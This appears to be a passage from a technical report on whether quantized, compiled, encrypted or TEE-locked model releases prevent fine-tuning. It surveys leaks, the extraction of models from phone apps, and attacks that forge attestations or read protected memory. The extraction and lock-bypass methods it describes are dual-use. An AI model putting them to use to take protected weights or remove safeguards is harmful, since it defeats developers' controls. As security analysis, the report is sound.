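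The developers chose these formats so that their models would fit on smaller machines or run faster on phones, and none appears to have intended to prevent training. The cases therefore test how well the formats alone prevent training, not what a determined developer could add to them.

### A leak in five bits

Around 28 January 2024, according to OODA Loop, a user called miqudev posted the language model miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that it was a leak. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that an employee of a customer with early access had released a quantized and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model based on Meta's Llama 2.

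miqudev, in *miqu-1-70b*, posted three files in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. The averages here assume 69 billion weights:

| Version | Size | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| "2-bit" | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |
| "4-bit" | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| "5-bit" | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |
| 16-bit original (not leaked) | about 138 GB | 16 |

The averages are higher than the names suggest because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some weights at higher precision.

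Two days after the leak, a user called 152334H published a 16-bit version computed from the five-bit file. According to 152334H, someone else's earlier conversion had got the shapes of some matrices wrong. The new version was almost three times as large as the five-bit file and no more precise, but it had the layout of an ordinary Llama model in PyTorch, the most widely used training software, so existing tools could load and train it. Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a model-hosting company's listing, gives the 16-bit version an average score of 76.59 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of public benchmarks.

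The first fine-tuned version followed a day later. Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) dates it to 31 January and describes it as a quick training run by the developers Undi and IkariDev to see how well fine-tuning miqu would work.

Another fine-tuned version, Senku, started from 152334H's conversion. *Senku 70B Full GGUF* reports a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model understands emotions. Its developer also published the changes separately so people who already had the leaked model could save bandwidth. The weights went from five bits to 16 for training, and the full model is again available in low-bit files, from two bits to five.

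Other people merged the model with existing ones, which doesn't require computing gradients. *miquliz 120B GGUF* describes a model built by stacking blocks of layers from miqu and another model with 70 billion weights. The result has about 120 billion weights because some of the blocks overlap. Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024) dates another merge to 29 February. It blended miqu's weights with those of a model for role-play and storytelling, and could handle up to 32,000 tokens. Both merges used 152334H's conversion, even though 152334H had added what the page calls a "NOMERGE license" to it.

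The files were still on Hugging Face about a year later, along with an edit from Mensch's account titled "Might consider attribution". Mistral may not have tried to get them removed.

Only one person had to properly convert the five-bit weights to 16-bit, and everyone else could download the result. Training the converted model took as much computation as training any other 16-bit model of that size, so the five-bit format's locking factor was close to 1.

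The leak provides less evidence of how much quality was lost to rounding. Nobody outside Mistral and its customers had the 16-bit original, so outsiders could not fine-tune both versions and compare them. Senku's score has no matching score for miqu before training, so it does not show how much the training helped. The four derivatives show that people could change the model's behaviour and combine it with other models. None is described as an agent, so they do not show that people could teach the model to carry out long tasks.

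### gpt-oss and its four-bit format

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 117 and 21 billion weights. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. The larger model has 128 experts per layer and uses four at a time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the expert weights are in MXFP4, a format that takes 4.25 bits per weight. These weights make up about 98% of the larger model and 91% of the smaller one. The file sizes imply that the remaining weights take 16 bits each.

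In MXFP4, each block of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scale, which is always a power of two and adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Each four-bit code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by the scale. For example, if the scale is 1/64, a weight of 0.04 is 2.56 times the scale. The nearest available value is 3, so the weight is stored as 3/64, or about 0.047.

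Dequantization stores the rounded weight, 0.047, as a 16-bit number, usually in BF16 format. This doesn't recover the original 0.04, but training can now make small updates that would be lost to rounding in the four-bit MXFP4 format. Near 0.047, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00024 apart, while MXFP4 values are about 0.016 apart, or 64 times as far.

Miqu was rounded after training, so its low-bit files were approximations of a better model. OpenAI rounded the expert weights in gpt-oss during post-training, the stage in which the model learned to reason and use tools, so the model could adapt to its four-bit weights. An outsider who dequantizes gpt-oss gets essentially the model that OpenAI tested and released.

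OpenAI chose the format to save memory, so that the larger model fits on one 80 GB GPU and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 GB. It was not trying to stop people from training the models. It published them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, advertised them as customizable, and called the freedom to modify open models one of their most useful properties. It also warned that determined attackers could fine-tune away the refusals.

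### How people fine-tune gpt-oss

When the gpt-oss models came out, the standard tools did not fully support training in their new format, MXFP4. LMSYS, a group that develops software for running language models, called this a limitation in *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), published 23 days after the release. Most existing fine-tuning examples converted the weights to BF16, which gave up MXFP4's advantages in memory and speed. LMSYS still listed several reasons to fine-tune the model, including changing its safety behaviour and improving its function calling (using tools through structured commands).

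Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and training models, does the conversion automatically, so no reverse engineering is needed. Hugging Face's documentation page *MXFP4* lists the hardware and software needed to run the four-bit weights directly. A later change to the library, *Fix MXFP4 quantizer validation to allow CPU inference with dequantize option*, lets people convert the weights to BF16 on a computer without a suitable GPU. A developer who hoped that a new format would hinder training would have to expect the makers of common libraries to add a converter, since many honest users need one.

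The conversion does take memory:

| Model | Published file | Same weights in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.7 GB | 41.8 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.3 GB | 233.7 GB |

Fine-tuning the models in 16 bits would take just as much memory if OpenAI had published them in that format. Someone without that much memory can keep the base model in four bits and train adapters alongside it, as in QLoRA.

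NVIDIA also converted its fine-tuned 16-bit copy back to MXFP4. Its second round of training used a low learning rate and simulated the rounding, which guards against the losses that Wu and colleagues measured after requantizing. On a test of reasoning in languages other than English, the smaller model's pass rate rose from 16% to 98%. The dataset came from OpenAI's own developer guides.

NVIDIA found that accuracy was lower when it skipped the 16-bit stage and trained with simulated rounding from the start. When it used its own four-bit format, NVFP4, for the final version, validation loss was 2% to 3% lower than with MXFP4. An outsider can therefore convert the weights out of the published format for training and then choose a different format for the result.

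Training directly in MXFP4 has also become more practical. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes training a model with the design of gpt-oss-20b on a standard industry benchmark. The final loss was 3.3350, compared with 3.3283 for BF16. Part of the gap arose because some weights kept flipping between two neighbouring levels. A fix for this closed half the gap that remained after earlier improvements and added little optimizer state. The four-bit run needed 5% more steps than BF16 to reach the benchmark's target loss, compared with 20% for plain MXFP4 training.

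This experiment tested training methods rather than adapting OpenAI's published weights. Still, it suggests that the shortage of training support in August 2025 came from a temporary gap in the software, not from an inherent limit of four-bit weights.

### What a compiler removes and what it keeps

Quantized releases usually keep the ordinary description of the network. A compiled release replaces it with instructions for one kind of device or runtime and drops much of what training software uses. Layer names may be missing, and the release no longer includes the training graph, the record of connections between operations that backpropagation follows in reverse. The runtime program has no rules for computing derivatives, because inference doesn't use them, and it may discard intermediate values before anyone can read them.

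A compiled model has to keep the numbers and the operations, or it could not run. Suppose a compiler translates a network with two weights, 0.5 and 3, into a program that multiplies its input by 0.5 and then by 3. The program has no labels identifying these numbers as weights and no code for computing derivatives. But anyone who recognizes the two multiplications can write the same network in PyTorch, which already has a derivative rule for multiplication.

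Compilers also combine operations to save time. If there were no nonlinear function between the two layers, a compiler could replace their two weights with the single number 1.5. Nobody could then recover the original pair from the compiled model, but the model would still be trainable. For the input 2 and the correct answer 5, the derivative of the loss with respect to the combined weight is −4 × 2 = −8. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the weight to 1.58 and reduces the loss from 4 to about 3.39.

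The operations are easier to recognize in formats that are close to a list of standard steps, such as "multiply by this matrix". They are harder to recognize in formats that store the model as machine code, because one matrix multiplication becomes a set of loops that a compiler has rearranged for a particular chip.

### Models in phone apps

The largest body of evidence comes from phones, where developers put models inside apps so the models can run without a server. Attackers can unpack an app and look for the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on attacking and defending such models, and cites the extraction of about 16,500 models from more than 200,000 apps.

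Someone who finds a model cannot necessarily train it. The most popular format for phones was TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), which Google now calls LiteRT. It has no function for computing gradients or reading intermediate values, so some researchers assumed that attackers could only run these models and observe their outputs.

For *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), Zhou, Gao and colleagues downloaded 173,905 Android apps from Google Play, found 674 that contained TFLite software, and extracted 244 models. Existing tools could convert only 16 of the models to PyTorch, so the format at first seemed to offer protection.

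The failures had ordinary causes. TFLite and PyTorch describe the same computations differently, and the tools could not translate between them. Zhou and colleagues built a program called REOM to handle the differences. These are the problems it met (a model could have more than one):

| Problem | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Structure changed by the compiler, for example to hold eight-bit weights | 156 | 156 |
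| Phone version of an operation that PyTorch does not have | 100 | 100 |
| Custom or outdated operation | 24 | 6 |
| Different conventions for an operation's inputs | 18 | 18 |

REOM converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%). All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations for which it found no standard equivalent. It also converted nine of ten models in another format, Caffe2, while existing tools converted two of the ten.

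Most of the converted models behaved almost exactly like the originals. On random inputs, the average difference in output was usually below 0.1% of the output's range, although it reached several per cent for some models. Zhou and colleagues also compared accuracy on real images for nine classifiers. The largest loss was 1.36 percentage points, for a model that identifies cassava diseases. Three models lost no accuracy, and a sign-language model became slightly more accurate.

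### Testing the recovered gradients

A converted model might run correctly and still give useless gradients. To check this, Zhou and colleagues used gradients from the PyTorch versions to create adversarial images, then tested those images on the original phone models. For comparison, they used the method of earlier attackers, who had no gradients from the phone model and worked with a similar public model instead.

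The table shows the share of images that fooled the nine phone models, from the least to the most vulnerable, with one standard attack:

| Size of the alteration | Gradients from the converted model | Gradients from a similar model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% to 89.0% | 0% to 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% to 96.1% | 0.2% to 19.6% |
| 1.0 | 96.3% to 100% | 2.0% to 41.4% |

Images altered using the recovered gradients fooled a general image classifier 89% of the time, with an alteration of 0.01. With the similar model's gradients, the rate was only 10%, even when the alteration was a hundred times larger.

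These are gradients with respect to the pixels, and Zhou and colleagues did not retrain any of the converted models. Retraining should be possible, because a gradient reaches the pixels only by passing back through every layer, and PyTorch can compute the derivatives for the weights along the way. The models were also small and mostly performed simple tasks. A large language model is likely to have more of the custom operations that REOM could not handle.

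### Machine code and obfuscation

Zhou and colleagues considered models compiled to machine code safe from their method, REOM. They gave the example of TVM, a compiler whose output no longer contains a list of recognizable operations, but added that other researchers might find a way to map the code back to standard operations. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a tool, REDLC, that recovers models from programs compiled with TVM. So compiling a model this way also raises the skill and effort an attacker needs without making recovery impossible, much as Shevlane warned when he listed compilation among the possible defences.

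A developer could go further and obfuscate the model, making it deliberately hard to read. Zhou and colleagues suggested splitting the model into several files, so that an attacker has to study the app's code to learn how they fit together. Alternatively, they suggested replacing the names of the operations with random strings and supplying a modified version of TFLite that can decode them. Either method would slow the app for honest users, since it would need extra time to load the separate files or extra time and memory to decode the names.

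Zhou and colleagues did not test either defence. Random names would probably defeat REOM as it stands, because it uses names to choose which standard operation to try first. But it then checks that choice by comparing outputs, so an attacker could skip the names and compare a disguised operation with every standard one, since there are not very many. A developer could make this harder by fusing several steps into one custom operation, which no single standard operation would match. The resulting model would be closer to the 18 that REOM failed to convert.

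Obfuscation has a more basic weakness when the attacker controls the device. The app must identify each operation to run it, so the phone contains everything needed to decode the names. One careful person could extract the model and publish an ordinary version, as 152334H did with miqu.

Researchers have put a lot of work into this kind of protection. About half of the defences in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues aim to protect developers' intellectual property, although only about a quarter of the attack papers concern it. The defences include encryption, trusted hardware and obfuscation. The review covers theft and other attacks on deployed models. It does not cover attempts to turn a tool into an agent, but an attacker attempting that would also have to extract the model first.

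### The Gemma 3n preview

Google provided a test with a language model when it announced Gemma 3n on 20 May 2025. The model comes in two sizes, with about 5 and 8 billion parameters, and uses several techniques to fit in a phone's memory. *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) invited people to try it in a browser through Google's AI Studio or on a device through Google's AI Edge tools. The on-device version was a downloadable compiled file with four-bit weights, which took up about 4.2 GB for the larger model.

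Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n model card* described the company as working with partners to bring the model to the open-source community "in the coming weeks", so Google was not using the format to prevent training. Developers who did not want to wait tried to reverse-engineer the file.

A user known as antimatter15 examined Gemma 3n's components and used the AI models Claude and Gemini to help interpret the operations and draft equivalent PyTorch code. SourcePulse's automatically written summary of the project, *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n*, describes findings about the model's memory-saving design but doesn't mention a version that runs. Another user, h4shy, published a raw conversion of the smaller Gemma 3n model as *gemma-3n-E2B-prototype-pytorch*. It left out the vision components, filled some gaps with generic values, and contained 975 million parameters, about a fifth of the full number.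 h4shy warned that it was unlikely to work even for inference.

Google released Gemma 3n's weights in the ordinary format on 26 June, 37 days after the announcement. Hugging Face's *Gemma 3n fully available in the open-source ecosystem!* (2025) included a notebook for fine-tuning the model on a free cloud computer. After that, there was little reason to continue the conversions.

The Gemma 3n preview is the best evidence among these cases that compilation can delay people trying to recover trainable weights, at least when the network's design is new. The miqu conversion took two days partly because miqu used the familiar Llama design, so it was clear where each weight belonged. With Gemma 3n, developers had to work out the design as well. But they had little incentive to hurry, because Google had promised the ordinary weights within weeks. A company that never intended to publish them would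 face more persistent attempts.

Hugging Face's page for the larger preview model lists 13 "finetunes", but this is weak evidence that people trained the model, since h4shy's incomplete conversion is also labeled a finetune.

### The missing part of Gemma 4

In 2026, hobbyists got further with a smaller target, the drafter from Google's Gemma 4 models. A drafter is an extra component that speeds up text generation by predicting the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass instead of producing each token separately. Google trained Gemma 4 with a drafter but left it out of the ordinary release and included it only in the compiled version for phones.

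The Hugging Face user shadowlilac noticed the difference and asked, in *Gemma 4 MTP*, why Google had removed the component. Someone replying on Google's behalf said that leaving it out kept the model compatible with standard software, and recommended the on-device version to anyone who wanted faster generation. shadowlilac instead started a project to extract the weights.

The effort succeeded for the drafter of one model, Gemma 4 E4B. In *gemma-4-E4B-mtp-drafter*, lainlives reports recovering all 42 of the drafter's weight tensors (arrays of numbers), which contain 78 million parameters, and rebuilding it as an ordinary PyTorch module. Another user, mirifiuto, independently extracted the same drafter and corrected one detail of the design. ChatGPT helped lainlives reconstruct the design, and Claude helped write and test the software. As such AI systems improve, undoing a compiled format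 will probably take less and less skill.

The recovered drafter worked, but the main model accepted its first guess only 35% of the time, while lainlives estimated that the full-precision version would reach at least 80%. The extracted weights had only four or eight bits each, and lainlives blamed the rounding for the difference.

That explanation is plausible but untested, since the 80% figure is an estimate. An undetected error in the reconstruction could also lower the acceptance rate. Running the same drafter in Google's own software and counting the accepted guesses would help separate the two causes.

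In lainlives' own program, the drafter slowed the model to about 0.7 times its normal speed. Each round produced an average of 1.35 tokens but needed at least two passes through the main model. The program's design caused most of the slowdown, because even an acceptance rate of 80% would have produced only 1.8 tokens for two passes. Faster inference software can check the drafter's guesses without the second pass.

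lainlives did not report training the recovered weights. The plan was to train a new drafter at higher precision, using the main model's internal values as data and the recovered design as a guide. So even where the rounding has damaged the numbers, a compiled file can reveal an architecture that makes a replacement easier to train.

As with Gemma 3n, Google then published the component itself. The Decoder's *Google speeds up Gemma 4 threefold with multi-token prediction* reports that the official drafters can make generation up to three times as fast, and Android Authority (2026) covered their release on 6 May. Until then, nobody could extract the drafters of the two larger Gemma 4 models (26 and 31 billion parameters) because Google had not released on-device versions of those models.

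## Field evidence: weights locked to trusted hardware or kept encrypted

A developer can also give users an encrypted file of the weights, which a chip decrypts only for software the developer has approved. If that software can't train the model and nothing leaks, the user can't get the weights to train them. But server chips from Intel and AMD don't reliably protect data from people who can open the machine. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke these chips' protections with devices costing less than $1,000. Encrypted files that don't depend on such chips protect the weights only from people without the key. Purely cryptographic alternatives are far too slow for large language models.

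### From encrypted file to answer

On a server, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is usually a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA offers a similar mode on GPUs such as the H100.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems inside TEEs, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for deciding which machines may decrypt a model. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, it is meant for AI labs whose customers insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control. OPAQUE's platform chief, Imran Siddique, explains the process in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

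1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a manifest, a file that identifies the model and lists the software and hardware allowed to run it.
2. The customer starts the inference software in a TEE. The processor computes a measurement of the software, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The software asks a key broker, a service run by a custodian, for a challenge that is valid only once.
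4. The processor signs an attestation, a report that ties together the challenge, the measurement and a temporary public key belonging to the software. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies a report too.
5. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the chip's manufacturer, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the challenge is fresh and that the measurement is on the list.
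6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the software in that TEE can open it.
7. The software decrypts the weights inside the TEE and answers the customer's queries.

If the customer adds a function that writes the weights to disk, the software's measurement changes and the broker doesn't release the key. The customer can't reuse an old report from the approved software either, because it would contain an old challenge.

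WCM also makes the software renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop answering and wipe its key. This lets a developer withdraw a model after release, which OpenAI can't do with gpt-oss. But the model also stops working for honest users when the broker shuts down or refuses to renew.

The link between attestation and key delivery is easy to get wrong in such systems. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol for opening an encrypted connection to a TEE. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented a relay attack, in which someone checks a genuine TEE but ends up encrypting data for a malicious machine. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among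 others. WCM is designed to resist relay attacks by having the broker encrypt the model's key for the temporary key named in the attestation. A relay could pass on the encrypted key but shouldn't be able to decrypt it.

### What the public demo leaves out

WCM's public demo uses no protected hardware. The broker and the inference software run in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder instead of a real key. Siddique ran it with an approved measurement, and the broker released the placeholder. When he changed the measurement, the broker refused to release it because the new measurement was not on the approved list.

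WCM also has 91 automatic checks. They cover the signatures on the manifest, the release decision, the handling of the key while the model runs, and the records for models derived from a protected one. The reference software passes them all, but the checks use CPU reports with invented certificates, and none verifies a GPU's signature.

So the demo and the checks test whether the rules work as written. They can't show that a chip keeps the key secret, or that the software erases the key from memory when permission lapses. Siddique himself notes that a Python program that marks a key as wiped has not necessarily wiped it.

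OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on real hardware, with an NVIDIA H100 and with AMD and Intel servers on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that the parts work together, but Microsoft and Google were presumably not trying to break into their own servers to steal the weights, as a hostile customer might.

### When the lock prevents training

A measurement identifies the approved software but doesn't make it safe. As Siddique points out, if the approved software has a function for exporting weights, it still has that function inside the TEE. To prevent training, a developer has to approve only software that doesn't offer training and make sure the key and the decrypted weights never leave the TEE, so that the user can't run backpropagation.

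Some inference programs let users load their own LoRA adapters, which can make training possible again. Suppose the two-weight network runs in a TEE, and the software lets the user add a number a to the hidden weight w₁. The user wants the input 2 to produce 5. With a = 0.01, the output is 3.06 and the loss is 3.7636. With a = −0.01, the output is 2.94 and the loss is 4.2436. Dividing the change in loss, −0.48, by the change in a, 0.02, gives −24, the same derivative that backpropagation gave. The user can train the adapter with this derivative without seeing either weight.

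This is the zeroth-order method that MeZO uses, and the TEE doesn't stop it. The developer can prevent it by having the software reject adapters from users, or accept only adapters the developer has signed.

A developer could instead approve software that includes a limited training function. For example, the software could screen the training data and keep the finished adapter inside the TEE. SpecDef and DLR-Lock can't distinguish approved training from other training.

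The same mechanism can protect safeguards that are outside the model. Casper and colleagues note that users of an open-weight model can easily switch off any input or output filter that comes with it. In a hardware-locked release, the filter can be part of the approved software, so a user who removes it changes the measurement and loses access to the key. The software could also limit the number of queries, which would slow distillation.

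None of this stops someone from putting the model in an agent program, which can run outside the TEE. A filter could refuse prompts that describe tools, but users could disguise those descriptions as ordinary text.

### Encrypted files that open in the user's own process

Encrypting a file is much simpler than running a whole model in a TEE. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) adds encryption to Safetensors, a common file format for model weights. The developer can post the encrypted file publicly and give the key only to authorized users.

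Each weight matrix has its own random encryption key, and a master key encrypts these keys. The names and shapes of the matrices stay readable so that existing software can navigate the file. A digital signature protects this information from tampering. The file can also contain rules about who may have the master key and what kind of machine may open the file.

When an authorized user loads the model, the program obtains the master key, decrypts each matrix the first time it is needed, and keeps the result in ordinary memory. The user's inference software then works as usual, but anyone who controls the process can read the weights. The library's save function writes an unencrypted file unless the user asks for encryption.

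Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the file but no key, and they leave the protection of the key service out of scope. They also mention fine-tuning as a possible use of the decrypted weights.

The encryption slows authorized users very little. Loading Qwen3-32B in Hugging Face's Transformers library took 108 seconds instead of 21, and the speed of generating text stayed about the same. An authorized user who wants to train the model therefore waits about a minute and a half longer, while anyone without authorization cannot even run it. Everyone who can run the model can also train it, which this kind of release is supposed to prevent.

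The rules in the file can't change that on an ordinary computer. The loading program checks some of them, but the user can alter that program because it runs on their machine. A remote key service can enforce the others by requiring an attestation before it releases the master key. If the loading program then runs in a TEE and keeps the weights there, the result is much like WCM, with the TEE providing the protection and the file format only delivering the weights.

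### Keeping a small part of the model inside

Running a whole language model in a TEE can be slow or impossible on the hardware people own. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers supported up to 512 MB of encrypted memory, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 GB even when each weight is stored in four bits. Some researchers have therefore proposed keeping a small part of the model in the TEE and running a disguised version of the rest on an ordinary GPU. ObfuscaTune, a design from 2024, keeps about 5% of the weights in the TEE, which would be 200 MB for the four-bit model.

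The disguise can work like the inserted matrix A from the theory section, except that one of the two steps happens inside the TEE, so the attacker can't cancel A by multiplying the matrices.

In a small example, a layer's weight matrix W has rows (0.9, −0.6) and (0.4, 0.1), and the TEE holds two secret numbers, 2 and 0.5. The developer divides the first column of W by 2 and the second by 0.5, so the GPU gets a matrix with rows (0.45, −1.2) and (0.2, 0.2). For the input (2, 1), the TEE multiplies the first entry by 2 and the second by 0.5, then sends (4, 0.5) to the GPU. The GPU computes (1.2, 0.9), the same result W would have given for the original input.

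Researchers broke several partitions of this general kind in 2024 and 2025. One weakness is that many protected models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. Suppose the public model's matrix has rows (0.88, −0.61) and (0.41, 0.11). Scaling a column changes its length but not its direction, so the attacker can look for the multiplier that brings each disguised column closest to its public counterpart. The best multipliers, about 1.97 and 0.51, recover every entry of W to within 2%.

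A developer can also hide the columns' directions by mixing the columns with a full secret matrix instead of scaling each one separately. But for a square layer, multiplying the input by such a matrix takes as much computation as running the layer. The TEE therefore saves no computation by offloading the layer, unless the secret matrix has a special structure that makes it quick to apply. A model trained from scratch is also safer from this attack because the attacker has no related public model to compare it with.

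Even a perfect disguise would not necessarily prevent training. The user controls the GPU and can add an adapter's output to (1.2, 0.9) before it goes back to the TEE. Backpropagation may then fail because the gradient must pass through steps hidden in the TEE, but the two-pass method would still work unless the TEE checked the GPU's results. ObfuscaTune was even designed to let companies fine-tune somebody else's model on private data without seeing the weights.

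### Physical attacks on the chips

All of these hardware locks assume that the TEE can keep a secret from the machine's owner. Most of the recent attacks on that assumption use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at around $170,000. They did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. A year later, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a more capable device from $159 worth of parts, not counting labour. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and Tom's Hardware describe two other attacks:

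| Attack | Class | Equipment cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Interposer for older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Interposer that reads traffic to DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel chip's attestation key, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Software only | None | Read and changed protected memory on AMD servers, and forged attestations |
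| DDRop, September 2026 | Interposer that interferes with DDR5 memory | $159 | Read protected memory and forged attestations on Intel TDX; also affects AMD SEV-SNP |

Forged attestations are the most direct threat to a system like WCM. With a key taken from a genuine Intel chip, an attacker can sign a report stating that an ordinary computer is a TEE running the approved software. The signature would be valid and the measurement correct, so the broker would encrypt the model's key for the attacker. Pogorelec reports that WCM has this limit, since a signature looks the same whether the chip or an attacker made it. The broker can reject a stolen key once somebody has revoked it, but the attacker may already have the weights by then.

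The GPU's own attestation didn't prevent this in tests. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation from a different computer, which let them run workloads, including the interface for a language model, without any protection.

The DDRop attack doesn't require stealing a key, but the attacker must control the server's software and have brief physical access to the machine, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The server's owner has both. Intel offers a stricter memory-protection mode that blocks the attack on other people's virtual machines, but attackers can still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they started themselves. This second case applies to a weight release, because the customer who wants the weights also starts the virtual machine.

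The manufacturers don't regard these as faults they have to fix. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail, that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to another attack that required access to the motherboard. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel also called TEE.fail out of scope, and that nobody had found evidence of criminals using the attack. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

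This position is reasonable for cloud computing. A bank that rents a server wants protection from other tenants and rogue software, and it can choose a cloud company that guards its buildings. In a hardware-locked weight release, however, the lock is supposed to stop the person who has physical access to the machine, and that person can work on it for months.

Chuang and colleagues see two partial remedies, which several blockchain projects are already adopting. The key service can require proof that the chip is in a secure data centre, or it can keep a list of individual processors in trusted places and refuse all others. Either remedy would help a developer who supplies a few large customers, but not one who wants anyone to be able to download the model and run it at home.

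The cost of extracting the weights limits the locking factor, κ, by the same formula as the cost of distillation. If the equipment and labour cost $20,000, κ could be as high as 41 for an adaptation that takes $500 of GPU time, but no higher than 1.04 for an agent-training run that costs $500,000.

### Program obfuscation

Cryptographers have long hoped to obfuscate a program so that anyone can run it without special hardware but learn nothing beyond its outputs. A model released in this form would have no readable weights or intermediate values, so nobody could backpropagate through it.

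In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this ideal for every program. They constructed a program that reveals a secret when given its own code. It contains the secret and two long random passwords, a and b. If the input is a, it returns b. If the input is a program, it runs that program on a and reveals the secret if the result is b.

Someone who has the code, however well disguised, can feed the program to itself. The program runs that copy on a, gets b, and reveals the secret. Someone who can only send in queries would have to guess a password, and has practically no chance of doing so. The code therefore always reveals something that the outputs alone would not.

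The theorem means that a developer can't count on a general method for letting people run any program without learning how it works. But it depends on a contrived program, and it doesn't rule out hiding the weights of a particular neural network.

Cryptographers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell which of them the developer obfuscated. For example, the two-weight network with weights 0.5 and 3 always gives the same output as the one with weights 1 and 1.5, so their obfuscated versions should look alike. This avoids the problem with Yang and colleagues' indistinguishability game, because identical outputs can't be used to tell the programs apart.

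The first candidate construction appeared in 2013, and by 2021 cryptographers had one that rests on well-studied assumptions. Such obfuscation is therefore probably possible in principle, but the constructions are currently far too slow for running a large language model.

The guarantee also protects only what a user can't learn from the function's outputs. A user can learn from a single query that both two-weight networks multiply their input by 1.5, then write a new one-weight network and train that. A language model would take far more queries to copy, but distillation would still limit how far obfuscation could raise the locking factor.

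### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets people compute with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy cipher shows the idea. The developer encrypts every number by multiplying it by a secret, 7. The weight 0.5 becomes 3.5. A user with the input 2 computes 3.5 × 2 = 7 and sends the result to the developer, who divides it by 7 and returns the correct output, 1. The user never sees the weight. (This cipher is easy to break, but real ones have the same useful property.)

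A drawback for a weight release is that the developer has to decrypt every output for the user, because anyone with the decryption key could also decrypt the weights. The user therefore depends on the developer almost as much as if the model ran on the developer's own server. The developer also has to check what it is decrypting, because a user could send in an encrypted weight, such as 3.5, and learn the real weight, 0.5, when the developer divides by 7.

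Homomorphic encryption doesn't prevent training, either. In many real schemes, anyone can encrypt a number, but only the developer can decrypt it. Suppose the user wants the output to be 3, which encrypts to 21, instead of 1, which encrypts to 7. With squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The user can compute its encrypted form, 2 × (7 − 21) × 2 = −56. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 then raises the encrypted weight from 3.5 to 4.06, which is 7 × 0.58. The underlying weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.58, as it would in ordinary training, without the user seeing either number.

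Zhu and colleagues note that researchers already use such methods for encrypted training. To block this training, the developer would have to refuse to decrypt any output without proof that it came from the original weights. These proofs would add computation to an already slow process.

Slowness is the main obstacle. Functions other than addition and multiplication, such as those between a transformer's layers, are especially hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues cite 2024 work in which a model with about 100 million parameters needed several minutes for a single forward pass, even with a GPU. If a pass takes three minutes and the time grows in proportion to the model's size, a model with 8 billion parameters would need four hours per token. Even if methods had become a thousand times faster since then, each token would still take about 14 seconds.

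Secure multi-party computation, a related approach, lets several parties work on the model together without revealing their data to one another. Zhu and colleagues think it is also hard to scale to large models, because the parties have to exchange so much data.

### OML's mix of methods

Since each method has a different weakness, Cheng and colleagues considered combining them in OML, which stands for "open, monetizable and loyal", so that owners could distribute a model for local use and still control who runs it. Their options include disguising the code, keeping part of the computation in a TEE, and using cryptography where its overhead is acceptable. For example, a developer could protect a small but essential part of the model with a slow, strong method and the rest with a fast, weaker one.

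A combination of protections is only as strong as the easiest way around it. Strong cryptography around a small part of the model doesn't help much if an attacker can recover the weakly protected bulk and train a substitute for the rest. The partitioned-layer example has the same weakness, since a related public model can supply the missing part.

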